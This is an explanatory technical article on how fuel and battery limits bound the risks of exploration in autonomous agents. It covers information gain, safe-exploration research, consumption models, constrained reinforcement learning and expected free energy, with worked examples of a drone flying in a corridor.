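# Exploration under resource limits: how fuel and battery constraints bound the cost of learning in autonomous agents

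## Why exploring is risky and what a fuel limit can do about it

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery drone, a planetary rover or a program that plays video games. An agent explores when it takes an action at least partly to learn from the outcome. Physical agents explore on a limited supply of fuel, battery charge or time, which must also cover their ordinary work and the return to a place where they can refill. Research on exploration under resource limits studies how to divide that supply and how far limiting it also limits the damage that exploring can do.

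An agent needs to explore because its knowledge is incomplete. A drone that knows one eight-minute route to a depot, and always flies the best route it knows, will never find out that a five-minute route exists. This conflict is a standing one in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a choice between actions the agent knows to give high rewards and actions that may give low rewards now but are informative about future gains. The crudest remedy is to act at random some of the time. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, with epsilon set to 0.1, the agent takes the action that looks best with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one at random. This is wasteful because a random pick is as likely to be an action the agent already understands as one it has never tried.

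### Measuring what an action teaches

A less wasteful explorer needs a measure of how much an action is likely to teach. The usual one is information gain, which rests on entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If an agent gives the possible answers to a question the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of its belief is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines the information gain from an experiment as the entropy before the result minus the entropy after it. The gain is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. An agent must choose an experiment before it knows the result, so it uses the expected information gain, which is the average gain over all possible results, weighted by their probability under the agent's model. *Optimal experimental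 design* (2024) credits this criterion to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

Suppose a drone assigns equal probability to a door being open or shut. The entropy of its belief is $-(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.5\log_2 0.5) = 1$ bit. A perfectly accurate observation reduces the entropy to zero, so it provides 1 bit of information, or 0.693 nats. A camera that is right only 90 percent of the time leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.531 bits.

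A single observation can also leave the agent less certain than it was. If the drone is already 90 percent sure that the door is open, and the same imperfect camera reports it shut, the drone's confidence drops to 50 percent and the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. Averaged over both possible reports, the observation still reduces entropy by about 0.21 bits, and this average reduction is never negative.

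The number depends on which question the designer picks. One bit about the colour of a wall counts as much as one bit about whether the way home is clear. The number also depends on the model, and Rainforth and colleagues concede that rougher rules of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model of the experiment. The formula also leaves out the resources that looking uses.

### States, actions, policies and beliefs

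The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It describes the world as a set of states, each containing everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a drone, that might be its position and remaining charge. In each state, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the largest expected total reward.

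Murphy uses the term absorbing state for a dead end, a state that leads only back to itself and gives no reward. A drone with a flat battery halfway down a tunnel is effectively in one. In a simulator this hardly matters, because the programmer starts a new episode and the agent keeps what it learned. In the real world, someone has to retrieve the drone, which may be impossible.

The agent often cannot observe the state directly. Two doorways may look alike to a camera, or a position sensor may drift. In the partially observable version of the model (a POMDP), the agent receives only observations. It uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Looking down a corridor may therefore be worth the battery charge it uses, even if it changes nothing else in the world, because it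 changes the belief.

The same method works when the agent doesn't know how the world behaves. An agent unsure how often gusts occur can hold a belief about their frequency and revise it as it flies. In principle, this removes the conflict between exploring and earning reward, because the best policy over beliefs already accounts for the value of information. In practice, computing that policy is, in Murphy's phrase, "wildly intractable" for all but small problems. Agents therefore use approximations, and an approximation that is good on average may still lead the agent into a dead end.

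### Mistakes with no way back

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early research agenda for preventing accidents in machine learning, includes safe exploration. It describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. These actions are risky because the agent does not understand their consequences well. A bad choice in an Atari game loses some points, but in the physical world it may destroy the agent or trap it. The paper gives the example of a robot helicopter that flies into the ground or damages property.

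Amodei and colleagues complained that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid such outcomes. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random. R-max, another standard method, steers the agent towards the unknown by treating anything untried as excellent. They suspected that more sophisticated methods could be worse, since consistently pursuing a bad plan may do more harm than scattered random actions. Engineers could hard-code an override, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but that works only when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all in advance. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, posed the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

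Roboticists had encountered this problem earlier. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced it to an assumption called ergodicity, which says that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Most guarantees for exploration methods relied on this assumption, but most physical systems violate it. A crashed helicopter, for example, does not recover on its own.

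They tested the effect of a safety requirement on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km patch of real Martian terrain for 15,000 time steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced the entropy of its height map by 3,214. When it had to keep a 98 percent probability of getting home, it reduced the entropy by 7,680, and at 70 percent by 35,975. The requirement helped because a stuck rover learns nothing further, but the rover learned less under the stricter requirement than under the looser one. This was a single patch of ground, though explorers with a safety requirement also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grid worlds. The advantage presumably disappears where there are few traps.

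Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more pessimistic result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform optimally, from whatever situation they are in, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently rule out an action. However often the action has failed, there is an environment consistent with everything seen so far in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever, and the guarantee must hold in that environment too. The agent therefore never stops trying every action. If destruction stays within reach, with a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ attempts, the probability of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and below one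 in 20,000 after 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. It also allows that the agent may escape destruction by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation for a capable machine. They point out that an agent that weighs the odds may at some stage decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and stop. That seems the right lesson, because the danger comes from exploring without limit, and a real agent has to accept that some questions will stay open. Running out of fuel ends any one run of attempts, although each refill allows another.

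### What it can mean to bound the cost

The claim that a resource limit bounds the cost of exploring can mean three different things, and it is easy to assume that one kind of limit gives the protection of another.

A fuel limit may mean a cap on how much the agent uses. This is enough for some problems. Murphy describes finding the best of several options within a fixed number of trials, then reporting the answer. Each trial uses up part of the budget but does no other harm. For a vehicle, it also matters where the energy runs out. A drone with an allowance of 10 units that uses all 10 flying away from its charger has kept to its limit but cannot get back. A cap on average use is weaker still. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) note in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* that an agent can satisfy a limit on expected total consumption and still run out between two visits to a charger.

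A guarantee of return instead requires that the agent always has enough fuel or charge left to reach a place where it can refill or stop safely. This doesn't limit total energy use, since an agent that always gets back can recharge and go out again for years. It also ensures only that a way back exists, regardless of what happens along it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta et al., 2016) tested the ability to return and the avoidance of unsafe ground separately in another Martian simulation. A rover that avoided unsafe ground but ignored the return journey soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. A rover that checked only whether it could return treated all the terrain as accessible, including dangerous slopes. The paper's method imposed both conditions, and its rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

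When no plan is certain to succeed, designers can limit the probability of losing the agent. Moldovan and Abbeel had to do this because requiring a certain return ruled out all safe exploration on their Martian map. Such a limit means little unless it specifies the period it covers. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80. But the robot has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 direct trips, and if a fatal trip scores zero, the direct route's expected total falls below the safe route's by the twenty-third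 trip.

Each of these meanings has a formal counterpart, a constraint that a planner can build into the choice of actions.

### Harm that bypasses the fuel gauge

The delivery robot also illustrates a risk that a fuel limit can't prevent, since the crowd could destroy it even with a full battery. If every time step uses the same amount of charge, the direct route takes half as much energy as the safe one, so a tight energy budget would push the robot towards the crowd.

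A fuel limit can prevent harm only to the extent that the harm depends on fuel use. It can prevent stranding, which happens when an agent runs out of fuel in the wrong place. It can also indirectly prevent some other accidents by limiting range. A drone that can travel only ten metres cannot hit anything eleven metres away, but the limit gives no protection within that range. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats an example from the 2016 agenda, in which a cleaning robot trying out faster ways to mop must not put the mop into an electrical outlet. That fatal movement uses about as much charge as a harmless one. Harm to bystanders may not affect the robot's energy use at all.

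Amodei and colleagues listed a broader remedy, bounded exploration, in which the agent experiments freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. Their example was a quadcopter flying high enough for a person or another control program to rescue it. A return reserve works on the same principle, but its boundary depends on battery charge as well as location. This makes it easier to monitor than most safety boundaries, because measuring charge is simpler than detecting every way a cleaning robot could cause damage with a mop.

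### A drone in a corridor

A small example shows the arithmetic of such reserves. A drone with 10 units of charge works in a straight corridor with its charger at position 0. It can move one position out, move one position back, or stay where it is and look. A move normally uses 1 unit, but in a gust it uses 2 and still covers only one position. Each move has an independent 0.1 probability of meeting a gust. Looking uses 1 unit and gives the drone information.

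Arriving home with 0 units counts as safe. Ajdarów and colleagues use the same convention in their model, where zero is still a valid level and exhaustion occurs only when an action needs more of the resource than the agent has left. A drone at position 1 with one unit of charge therefore gets home in still air but not in a gust.

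## Writing fuel into the model and choosing the kind of limit

A planner can protect the corridor drone's charge only if its model includes the charge. One way to include it is a consumption model, in which the resource level is a whole number between zero and the agent's capacity. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, were the first to combine a consumption model with the random outcomes of a Markov decision process.

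### How the level falls and rises

The designer supplies a capacity, a cost for every action in every state, and a list of reload states, such as charging stations. If the agent is at level $\ell$ and takes an action that costs $c$, its next level is

$$\ell' = \begin{cases} \ell - c & \text{outside a reload state, if } c \le \ell, \\ \text{cap} - c & \text{in a reload state, if } c \le \text{cap}, \\ \bot & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

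The symbol $\bot$ stands for exhaustion. Once the level is $\bot$, it stays there, even at a charger. The refill takes effect as the agent leaves the charger, so the fuel used by the agent's next action is subtracted from a full tank.

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) includes an example with a capacity of 20 units. An agent starts with 2 units and shuttles between a work site and a charger, using 2 units to reach the charger and 1 to return. Its levels are 2, 0, and then 19 and 17 alternating forever. On another route, which has no charger, successive actions use 5, 1 and 2 units in a repeating cycle. Starting from a full tank, the agent's levels are 20, 15, 14, 12, 7, 6, 4, and then $\bot$, because the next action needs 5 units.

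In this rule, the fuel used depends on the state and the action but not on chance, whereas the corridor drone uses 1 unit for a move in still air and 2 in a gust. Adding a "caught in a gust" state solves this. Every move uses 1 unit and, with probability 0.1, leads to that state, where the only available action uses 1 more unit and completes the move.

Consumption models also treat a refill as a single event that always fills the tank. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues justify this with the example of an electric vehicle that plugs in and waits until it is fully charged. The simplification omits the length of the wait and rules out leaving early with half a charge. An energy model can represent both. It attaches a positive or negative whole number to every transition, and the agent adds that number to its energy level. A flight might be −3, and ten minutes on the charger might be +2.

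This flexibility made energy models harder to solve. The most basic question about them is whether the agent can keep its energy level from ever going negative. When an opponent controls part of the environment, answering it is at least as hard as solving a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token around a graph and compete over the long-run average reward. In 2020 nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for these games, and Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues called this the main limitation of energy models. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) removes that limitation. For a game of size $N$ with $k$ random positions, its algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$, including a game with no randomness, but grows very steeply with $k$. The algorithm solves for average rewards, and is not yet a planner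 for a vehicle whose battery has a maximum charge.

Solar charging needs a further change, because the gain depends on where the agent is and when. If a panel at position $x$ collects $g(x,t)$ units during time step $t$, the level becomes

$$\ell' = \min\big(\text{cap},\ \ell - c + g(x,t)\big), \qquad \text{provided } c \le \ell .$$

The condition is cautious because it requires the agent to have enough charge for the action before adding any energy from sunlight. The state must include the time of day, since a ledge that provides 3 units at noon provides none at midnight. Dividing the day into hours multiplies the number of states by 24, and uncertain cloud cover adds more. There may also be nowhere the agent can count on fully recharging.

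### In the state or beside it

The right action usually depends on how much energy is left. In the example with capacity 20, the agent at the work site can also gamble on reaching a target. The gamble uses 5 units and succeeds half the time. If it fails, the agent needs another 5 units to get back to the charger. The agent can reach the target only by gambling, but it may run out if it always gambles. If it gambles only when it has at least 10 units, and otherwise goes to refill, it never runs out and eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

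The obvious way to let a policy depend on the battery level is to make the level part of the state. The drone could reach 11 positions in the corridor with a full battery, and the battery has 12 possible conditions (levels 0 to 10, plus exhaustion), so the model grows from 11 states to 132. Any ordinary planning or learning method will then work without modification. However, the number of states grows in proportion to the battery's capacity, so a battery metered in thousands of units makes the model thousands of times larger. Coarser units make the model smaller, but to stay safe the designer must then round each action's energy use up and every battery level down. Ajdarów and colleagues similarly recommend that if the battery sensor may be off by a known amount, the planner should subtract that amount from the reading.

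The alternative is to leave the states as they are and track the level with a separate counter. A counter for 1,000 units needs 10 bits of memory, and one for a million needs 20. For each state, the policy stores a short list of cut-off levels, like the 10 units in the gambling example, and the action to take between one cut-off and the next. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues proved that such a policy is enough to avoid exhaustion while visiting a set of targets again and again with probability 1. Their algorithm finds such a policy, if one exists, in time polynomial in the number of digits in the capacity. If the levels were stored in the states, the running time would grow with the capacity itself.

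In 2021, Blahoudek and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated underwater vehicle in random ocean currents. The vehicle moved on square grids of up to 50 by 50 cells and could choose between low-energy movements with uncertain results and high-energy ones that always worked. Their tool, FiMDP, tracks the energy level separately from the states. They compared it with Storm, an established program for checking probabilistic models, which they ran on the same problems with the level written into the states. Storm was faster on the smallest problems, which they attributed to its efficient C++ code. FiMDP was faster on all the others, and its running time did not rise with the capacity.

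The drawback of the separate counter is that it does not measure how quickly the agent finishes its work. The algorithm guarantees that the vehicle will reach its target eventually, but in 10,000 simulated runs on a 20 by 20 grid, the basic version of the policy never got there within 200 steps. Breaking ties in favour of actions more likely to make progress reduced the average to 51 steps, and ignoring progress that depended on outcomes with less than a 50 percent chance reduced it to 15. These are rules of thumb, and the paper gives small examples in which they lead to poor choices. Minimising the expected time exactly would require a kind of calculation for which no polynomial-time method was known as of 2021.

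### Four ways to limit consumption

Once the model includes the fuel or battery level, the designer still has to decide how to limit its use. The mildest option is to have the agent maximise its expected reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit it uses. The penalty is the same for the last unit in the battery as for the first. In the corridor, going one position deeper and back uses 2.2 units on average at any depth. The drone should therefore keep going if each extra position is worth more than $2.2\lambda$, however little charge it has left, and stay at home if each is worth less.

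An expected-total constraint replaces the price with a budget $B$. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B .$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book and which underlies most work on safe reinforcement learning. The usual solution method again applies a penalty $\lambda$ to each unit consumed. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while average consumption is over the budget and lowers it while consumption is under, so the designer no longer has to guess its value, but the penalty is still the same for every unit.

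Such a budget can fail to prevent exhaustion for two reasons. The first is timing. Suppose a drone with a capacity of 10 units makes two trips with a recharge in between, and needs 12 units for the first trip and 4 for the second. The total of 16 is below the 20 units that two full batteries supply, but the drone runs out on the first trip, even though nothing about the trips is random. A consumption model detects this because it checks the level after every action. The second reason is averaging. Trips that use little energy bring down the average, but they don't keep the drone from running out on trips that use too much.

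A chance constraint caps the probability of exhaustion at some small $\delta$. A sure constraint requires that exhaustion not happen in any outcome the model allows. In a model with finitely many states and actions, this is the same as requiring a probability of zero, because any run that ends in exhaustion does so after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability.

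### How far the drone may go

Suppose the corridor drone plans its whole trip in advance. It will fly out to depth $d$, look once, and fly straight back. It makes $2d$ moves, so it needs $2d + 1$ units of charge plus one more for each gust, or $2.2d + 1$ on average. These figures count all the charge the trip needs, even if the drone doesn't have that much. A battery of 10 units can't deliver more than 10, so a limit on the charge it actually delivers wouldn't rule out any plan.

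| Depth | Average charge needed | Worst case | Probability of running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 13 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 17 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 12.0 | 21 | 100% |

An expected-total limit of 10 units permits depth 4. That trip leaves enough spare charge for one gust, but the probability of two or more gusts in eight moves is $1 - 0.9^8 - 8(0.1)(0.9^7) = 0.187$. The drone therefore runs out of charge on nearly one flight in five, although the plan meets the limit. If the planner may choose at random between plans, it can send one flight in eleven to depth 5, from which the drone never returns, and still meet the limit because the average is then exactly 10.

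Under a 1 percent chance constraint, the drone may go to depth 3, where it runs out only if it meets at least four gusts in six moves. Under the sure constraint, it may go only to depth 2, where it has 1 unit left even if it meets a gust on every move.

A designer could instead penalize the drone for running out, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a look is worth 1 point per position of depth, and the drone radios its findings home, so they count even if it is lost. With a penalty below about 3.5 points, the best plan is a one-way trip to depth 7. The best depth is 4 for penalties between 3.5 and 5.4 points, 3 between 5.4 and 787, and 2 above 787. If the findings become twice as valuable, all these thresholds double, so a penalty that once kept the drone at depth 3 may no longer do so. Under a chance constraint, the limit on the probability of running out stays the same whatever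 the findings are worth.

The chance constraint depends on correct probabilities. Suppose gusts cluster, so that one flight in ten is windy throughout and the rest are calm. The average charge needed at depth 3 is still 7.6 units, but the drone now runs out in 10 percent of flights instead of 0.13 percent. At depth 2 it still always gets home, because the sure constraint assumes only that no move uses more than 2 units. That constraint shortens the drone's range, and would shorten it further if a very rare storm could make a move use 5 units.

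All these figures apply to a fixed plan. A drone that checks its charge on the way and turns back early can do better under every limit.

### Learning with the remaining budget in view

Most safe reinforcement learning methods work with expected totals. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, point out that the policies these methods learn usually depend on the ordinary state alone, although it is natural for an agent to act differently when it has little of its budget left. They apply the first approach above, adding the remaining budget to the state, to learning agents. Their budget $z$ can cover any cost that accumulates and never goes down, such as time spent in a danger zone. It starts at $d$ and changes by

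$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $l$ is the safety cost of the action and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. In the experiments $\gamma$ is 1, which makes this the consumption rule without the refill.

Once $z$ is negative, the agent's usual cost is replaced by an infinite one. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this altered problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1 and performs at least as well as any other policy that does. Computers can't learn from infinite costs, so in practice the method uses a large number $n$ instead. As $n$ grows, the optimal cost approaches that of the infinite version. These changes are made in the environment's code, so existing learning algorithms can run on it almost unchanged.

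Including the fuel or battery level in the state also lets a designer rewrite a chance constraint as an expected-total constraint, which standard methods can handle. An agent can run out at most once per trip, so if the model records 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the expected total equals the probability of running out. Much of the expected-total limit's weakness in the corridor came from adding up units of battery charge when the designer cared about drones running out.

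Sootla and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to swing upright. With the remaining budget added to the agent's state, all three stayed within the budget on every test run. Versions of the same algorithms with an adjustable penalty sometimes exceeded it. This can happen even when the physics involves no randomness. On a double pendulum, the methods that limited average use of the budget learned to exceed it from some starting positions and stay under it from others, so they met the limit on average.

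When Sootla and colleagues kept the large penalty for exceeding the budget but hid the remaining budget from the agent, it became too cautious on the double pendulum, leaving much of its budget unused and doing the task worse. An agent that can see its budget can also adapt to a new one without retraining. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 in later tests.

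The guarantee is weaker for trained agents than for the ideal policy in the theorem. In Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated robot tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced overspending on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above partly reversed this reduction, probably because of numerical problems in training. Sootla and colleagues also tried limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. This performed nearly as well as their method on some tasks but could still leave a significant number of runs over budget. Such a limit would be strict in the corridor, where the worst 1 percent of flights to depth 3 need 10.13 units on average, slightly more than the drone has.

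For exploration, Sauté RL's most serious limitation is that the agent learns to respect its budget partly by exceeding it during training. This is harmless in a simulator but not for a drone learning on its own battery. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) applied the technique to this problem. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applied state augmentation to constrained agents that run indefinitely and aim for a high average reward.

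## Weighing information against fuel in one objective

A limit on consumption rules out some trips but does not rank the ones it allows. A drone with enough charge to inspect either of two corridors still has to decide which to inspect, or whether to save the charge for deliveries. To rank its options, it needs a score that covers both what it expects to learn and what it expects to use up or put at risk. Researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, build such a score by writing the agent's goals as probabilities, which puts goals and information gain in the same units. Roboticists working on informative path planning more often start from a travel budget.

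### Expected free energy

Suppose an agent is considering a policy $\pi$. Its belief about the hidden state $x$ it will end up in is $Q(x|\pi)$, and after an observation $o$ its belief will be $Q(x|o)$. The designer supplies a preference distribution $\tilde p(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations the agent should seek. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define the expected free energy of the policy at one future time step as

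$$\text{EFE}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(x|\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big].$$

Here $\tilde p(o,x)$ is a copy of the agent's model of the world, altered so that it predicts preferred outcomes. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, this copy factors into $\tilde p(o)\,Q(x|o)$. Substituting that and collecting the two belief terms gives

$$\text{EFE}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(x|o)}{Q(x|\pi)}\right].$$

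The first term is small when the policy is likely to lead to preferred observations. The second is the expected information gain, in nats. Lower scores are better, and a policy's score improves when preferred observations become more likely or the expected information gain rises. The agent scores a whole plan by adding the values for all its time steps.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, split the same quantity differently, as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers, and ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what it would observe in the predicted states. They compare the effect of the ambiguity term to looking for lost keys at night by searching first under the streetlight, where it is easy to see whether the keys are there. They also argue that the risk term makes agents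 avoid disfavoured outcomes, which they consider crucial for uses such as robot-assisted surgery. How strongly an agent avoids these outcomes depends on the probabilities in the preference distribution.

### When information counts against a policy

Supporters of active inference have often presented the information term as a consequence of a more basic principle. On this view, living things act to minimise variational free energy, a measure of how badly their beliefs account for what they observe, and an agent planning ahead must therefore minimise its expected value. Millidge and colleagues checked this by carrying the present-time formula into the future with as few changes as possible. The present-time formula contains the belief after the observation, where expected free energy has the belief before it. The result is what they call the free energy of the future:

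$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(x|o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln \tilde p(o|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(x|o)}{Q(x|\pi)}\right].$$

Information gain has a plus sign in the free energy of the future. All else being equal, an observation worth 0.693 nats lowers a policy's expected free energy by 0.693 but raises its free energy of the future by the same amount. An agent that minimises the free energy of the future therefore pursues its goals while exploring as little as possible. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues concluded that the drive to explore is built into the definition of expected free energy and does not follow from minimising free energy.

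The change of sign also depends on where the designer puts the preferences. The formula above puts them into what the agent expects to observe in each state, $\tilde p(o|x)$. If the preferences instead apply only to observations, as in the expanded formula for expected free energy, the free energy of the future reduces to $-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln \tilde p(o)]$, and the agent neither seeks information for its own sake nor avoids it.

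Later work derives the information term in other ways. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) recovers expected free energy from variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, although the designer still has to choose to add these priors. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues against this approach because it builds information-seeking into the agent's model at a fixed weight. It treats information-seeking as a constraint instead, so the agent can stop seeking information when the constraint is already satisfied. This would suit a battery-powered agent, which needs a criterion for when to stop exploring.

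In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) recommend the free energy of the future, which penalises information gain, for safety-critical work, where designers want to minimise unexpected behaviour. They recommend expected free energy, which rewards information gain, for areas such as research and corporate strategy, or where mistakes do little harm. But penalising information gain is a poor way to avoid danger. A drone that is unsure whether its way home is clear ought to check, and the penalty discourages it from doing so.

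### Turning a fuel gauge into a preference

To bring fuel into the score, the designer treats the reading on the gauge as one of the observations and gives each reading a probability. Walters and colleagues use a Boltzmann distribution, a standard form from physics that makes an outcome exponentially less probable as its loss $L$ rises:

$$\tilde p(L) = \frac{e^{-\beta L}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The factor $\beta$ converts loss into nats. Designers can set it by deciding how many times more desirable the best outcome is than the worst, taking the natural logarithm of that ratio, and dividing by the difference in loss between the two.

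If the loss is the charge used, and the preference distribution makes a reading twice as probable for each extra unit left in the battery, then $\beta = \ln 2 = 0.693$. One unit of charge then counts as much as 1 bit of information, so the drone will use a unit on a look only if it expects to learn more than 1 bit. A penalty on consumption also sets a constant exchange rate between charge and information. But a preference distribution can have any shape. A designer could give probability 0.001 to an empty battery and divide the remaining 0.999 equally among the other readings. The amount of charge used would then not affect the drone's choices as long as the battery didn't run out.

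The exchange rate also determines how much the agent explores. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) shows that flattening the preference by a factor $\tau$ has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying the information terms by $\tau$. The agent learned a model of its surroundings from scratch in four simulated control tasks where the reward gave no guidance until it had found the goal. By its tenth attempt, it kept a pendulum upright 75 percent of the time, kept a pole on a cart upright 89 percent of the time, and held the tip of a two-link arm above a target height 21 percent of the time. It outperformed the standard learning methods tested on all three measures. Without the information terms, the agent failed to reach the goal on its tenth attempt in three of the four tasks, although random actions reached it.

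One preference scale worked for all four tasks. Nuijten and de Vries varied the scale on three of them, and the agent still succeeded with every random seed when it was as low as a tenth of that value. By contrast, the best weight for an exploration bonus added to a competing method changed from task to task. This is good evidence that designers need not tune curiosity very finely. The results offer little guidance on how heavily to penalize an empty battery, because the agents in these tasks had no battery.

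### What an empty battery costs in nats

The corridor drone shows how such a weight works. At depth 4, the drone can look to see whether a door is open, which gives it 1 bit (0.693 nats) of information. It always has enough charge to get there and look, but it has a 0.187 probability of running out on the way back. It can also stay at its charger and learn nothing.

Suppose that the only preference is between the battery running out, with probability $\varepsilon$, and not running out, with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Compared with staying, the trip adds an expected loss of

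$$0.187 \times \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected loss is 1.29 nats, which is more than the look is worth, so the drone stays. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the expected loss is 0.55 nats, so the drone goes. The drone's decision changes at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.024. Few designers could say whether the preferred probability of an empty battery should be 1 percent or 5 percent, yet that setting determines whether the drone makes a trip that it fails to complete nearly one time in five.

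Even with the smaller value, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the drone goes to depth 4 if a look there answers two independent yes-or-no questions, which makes it worth 1.39 nats. To keep the drone at home when the look is worth 10 bits, the designer would have to set $\varepsilon$ below about $8 \times 10^{-17}$. Any nonzero $\varepsilon$ gives ruin a finite penalty, which enough information can always outweigh. Only $\varepsilon = 0$ excludes ruin, since it makes the loss infinite for any trip that could end in exhaustion. This acts as a sure constraint and would keep the drone at depth 2 or less. If every available plan carried some chance of exhaustion, however, all the scores would be infinite and the drone could not rank them.

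Two modelling choices can also change the decision. The calculation counts an empty battery once, but a planner that scores every time step might count it repeatedly. If the battery is empty for two of the scored steps, the expected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ doubles to 1.10 nats and the drone stays. If the designer includes whether the battery runs out among the hidden states, the drone gains another 0.48 nats from finding out whether it got home, which should not count as a reason to fly.

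*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes expected free energy as information gain augmented with "costs or constraints". A finite preference about battery charge acts as a cost. A designer can impose a constraint separately by bounding the probability of violating a specified outcome, as van de Laar and colleagues did in active inference.

### Paying for facts that change nothing

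A score that rewards information directly can also make an agent use battery charge to learn facts it doesn't need. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that expected free energy makes agents seek more information than a particular task requires. They regard this as an advantage because it accounts for curiosity.

Suppose a drone can fly home through a doorway that is equally likely to be open or shut. The route takes 4 units of charge if the door is open and 10 if it is shut, because the drone must then turn back and go another way. A second route always takes 7 units. Without looking, the drone expects to use 7 units whichever route it picks. If it first uses 1 unit to check the door, it expects to use $1 + 0.5(4) + 0.5(7) = 6.5$ units in total, so looking saves half a unit. Now suppose the second route takes only 5 units. Looking first then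 raises the expected use from 5 units to 5.5. Looking provides 1 bit of information in both cases, so a drone that values a bit at 1 unit of charge will look both times, and in the second case it wastes half a unit on average.

Friston and colleagues describe a planner that partly accounts for the difference. An ordinary active-inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions, ignoring how it would change its plan after learning something. Their agent scores actions recursively. For each action, it takes each possible observation, works out what it would then believe, scores its best next moves given that belief, and averages the results.

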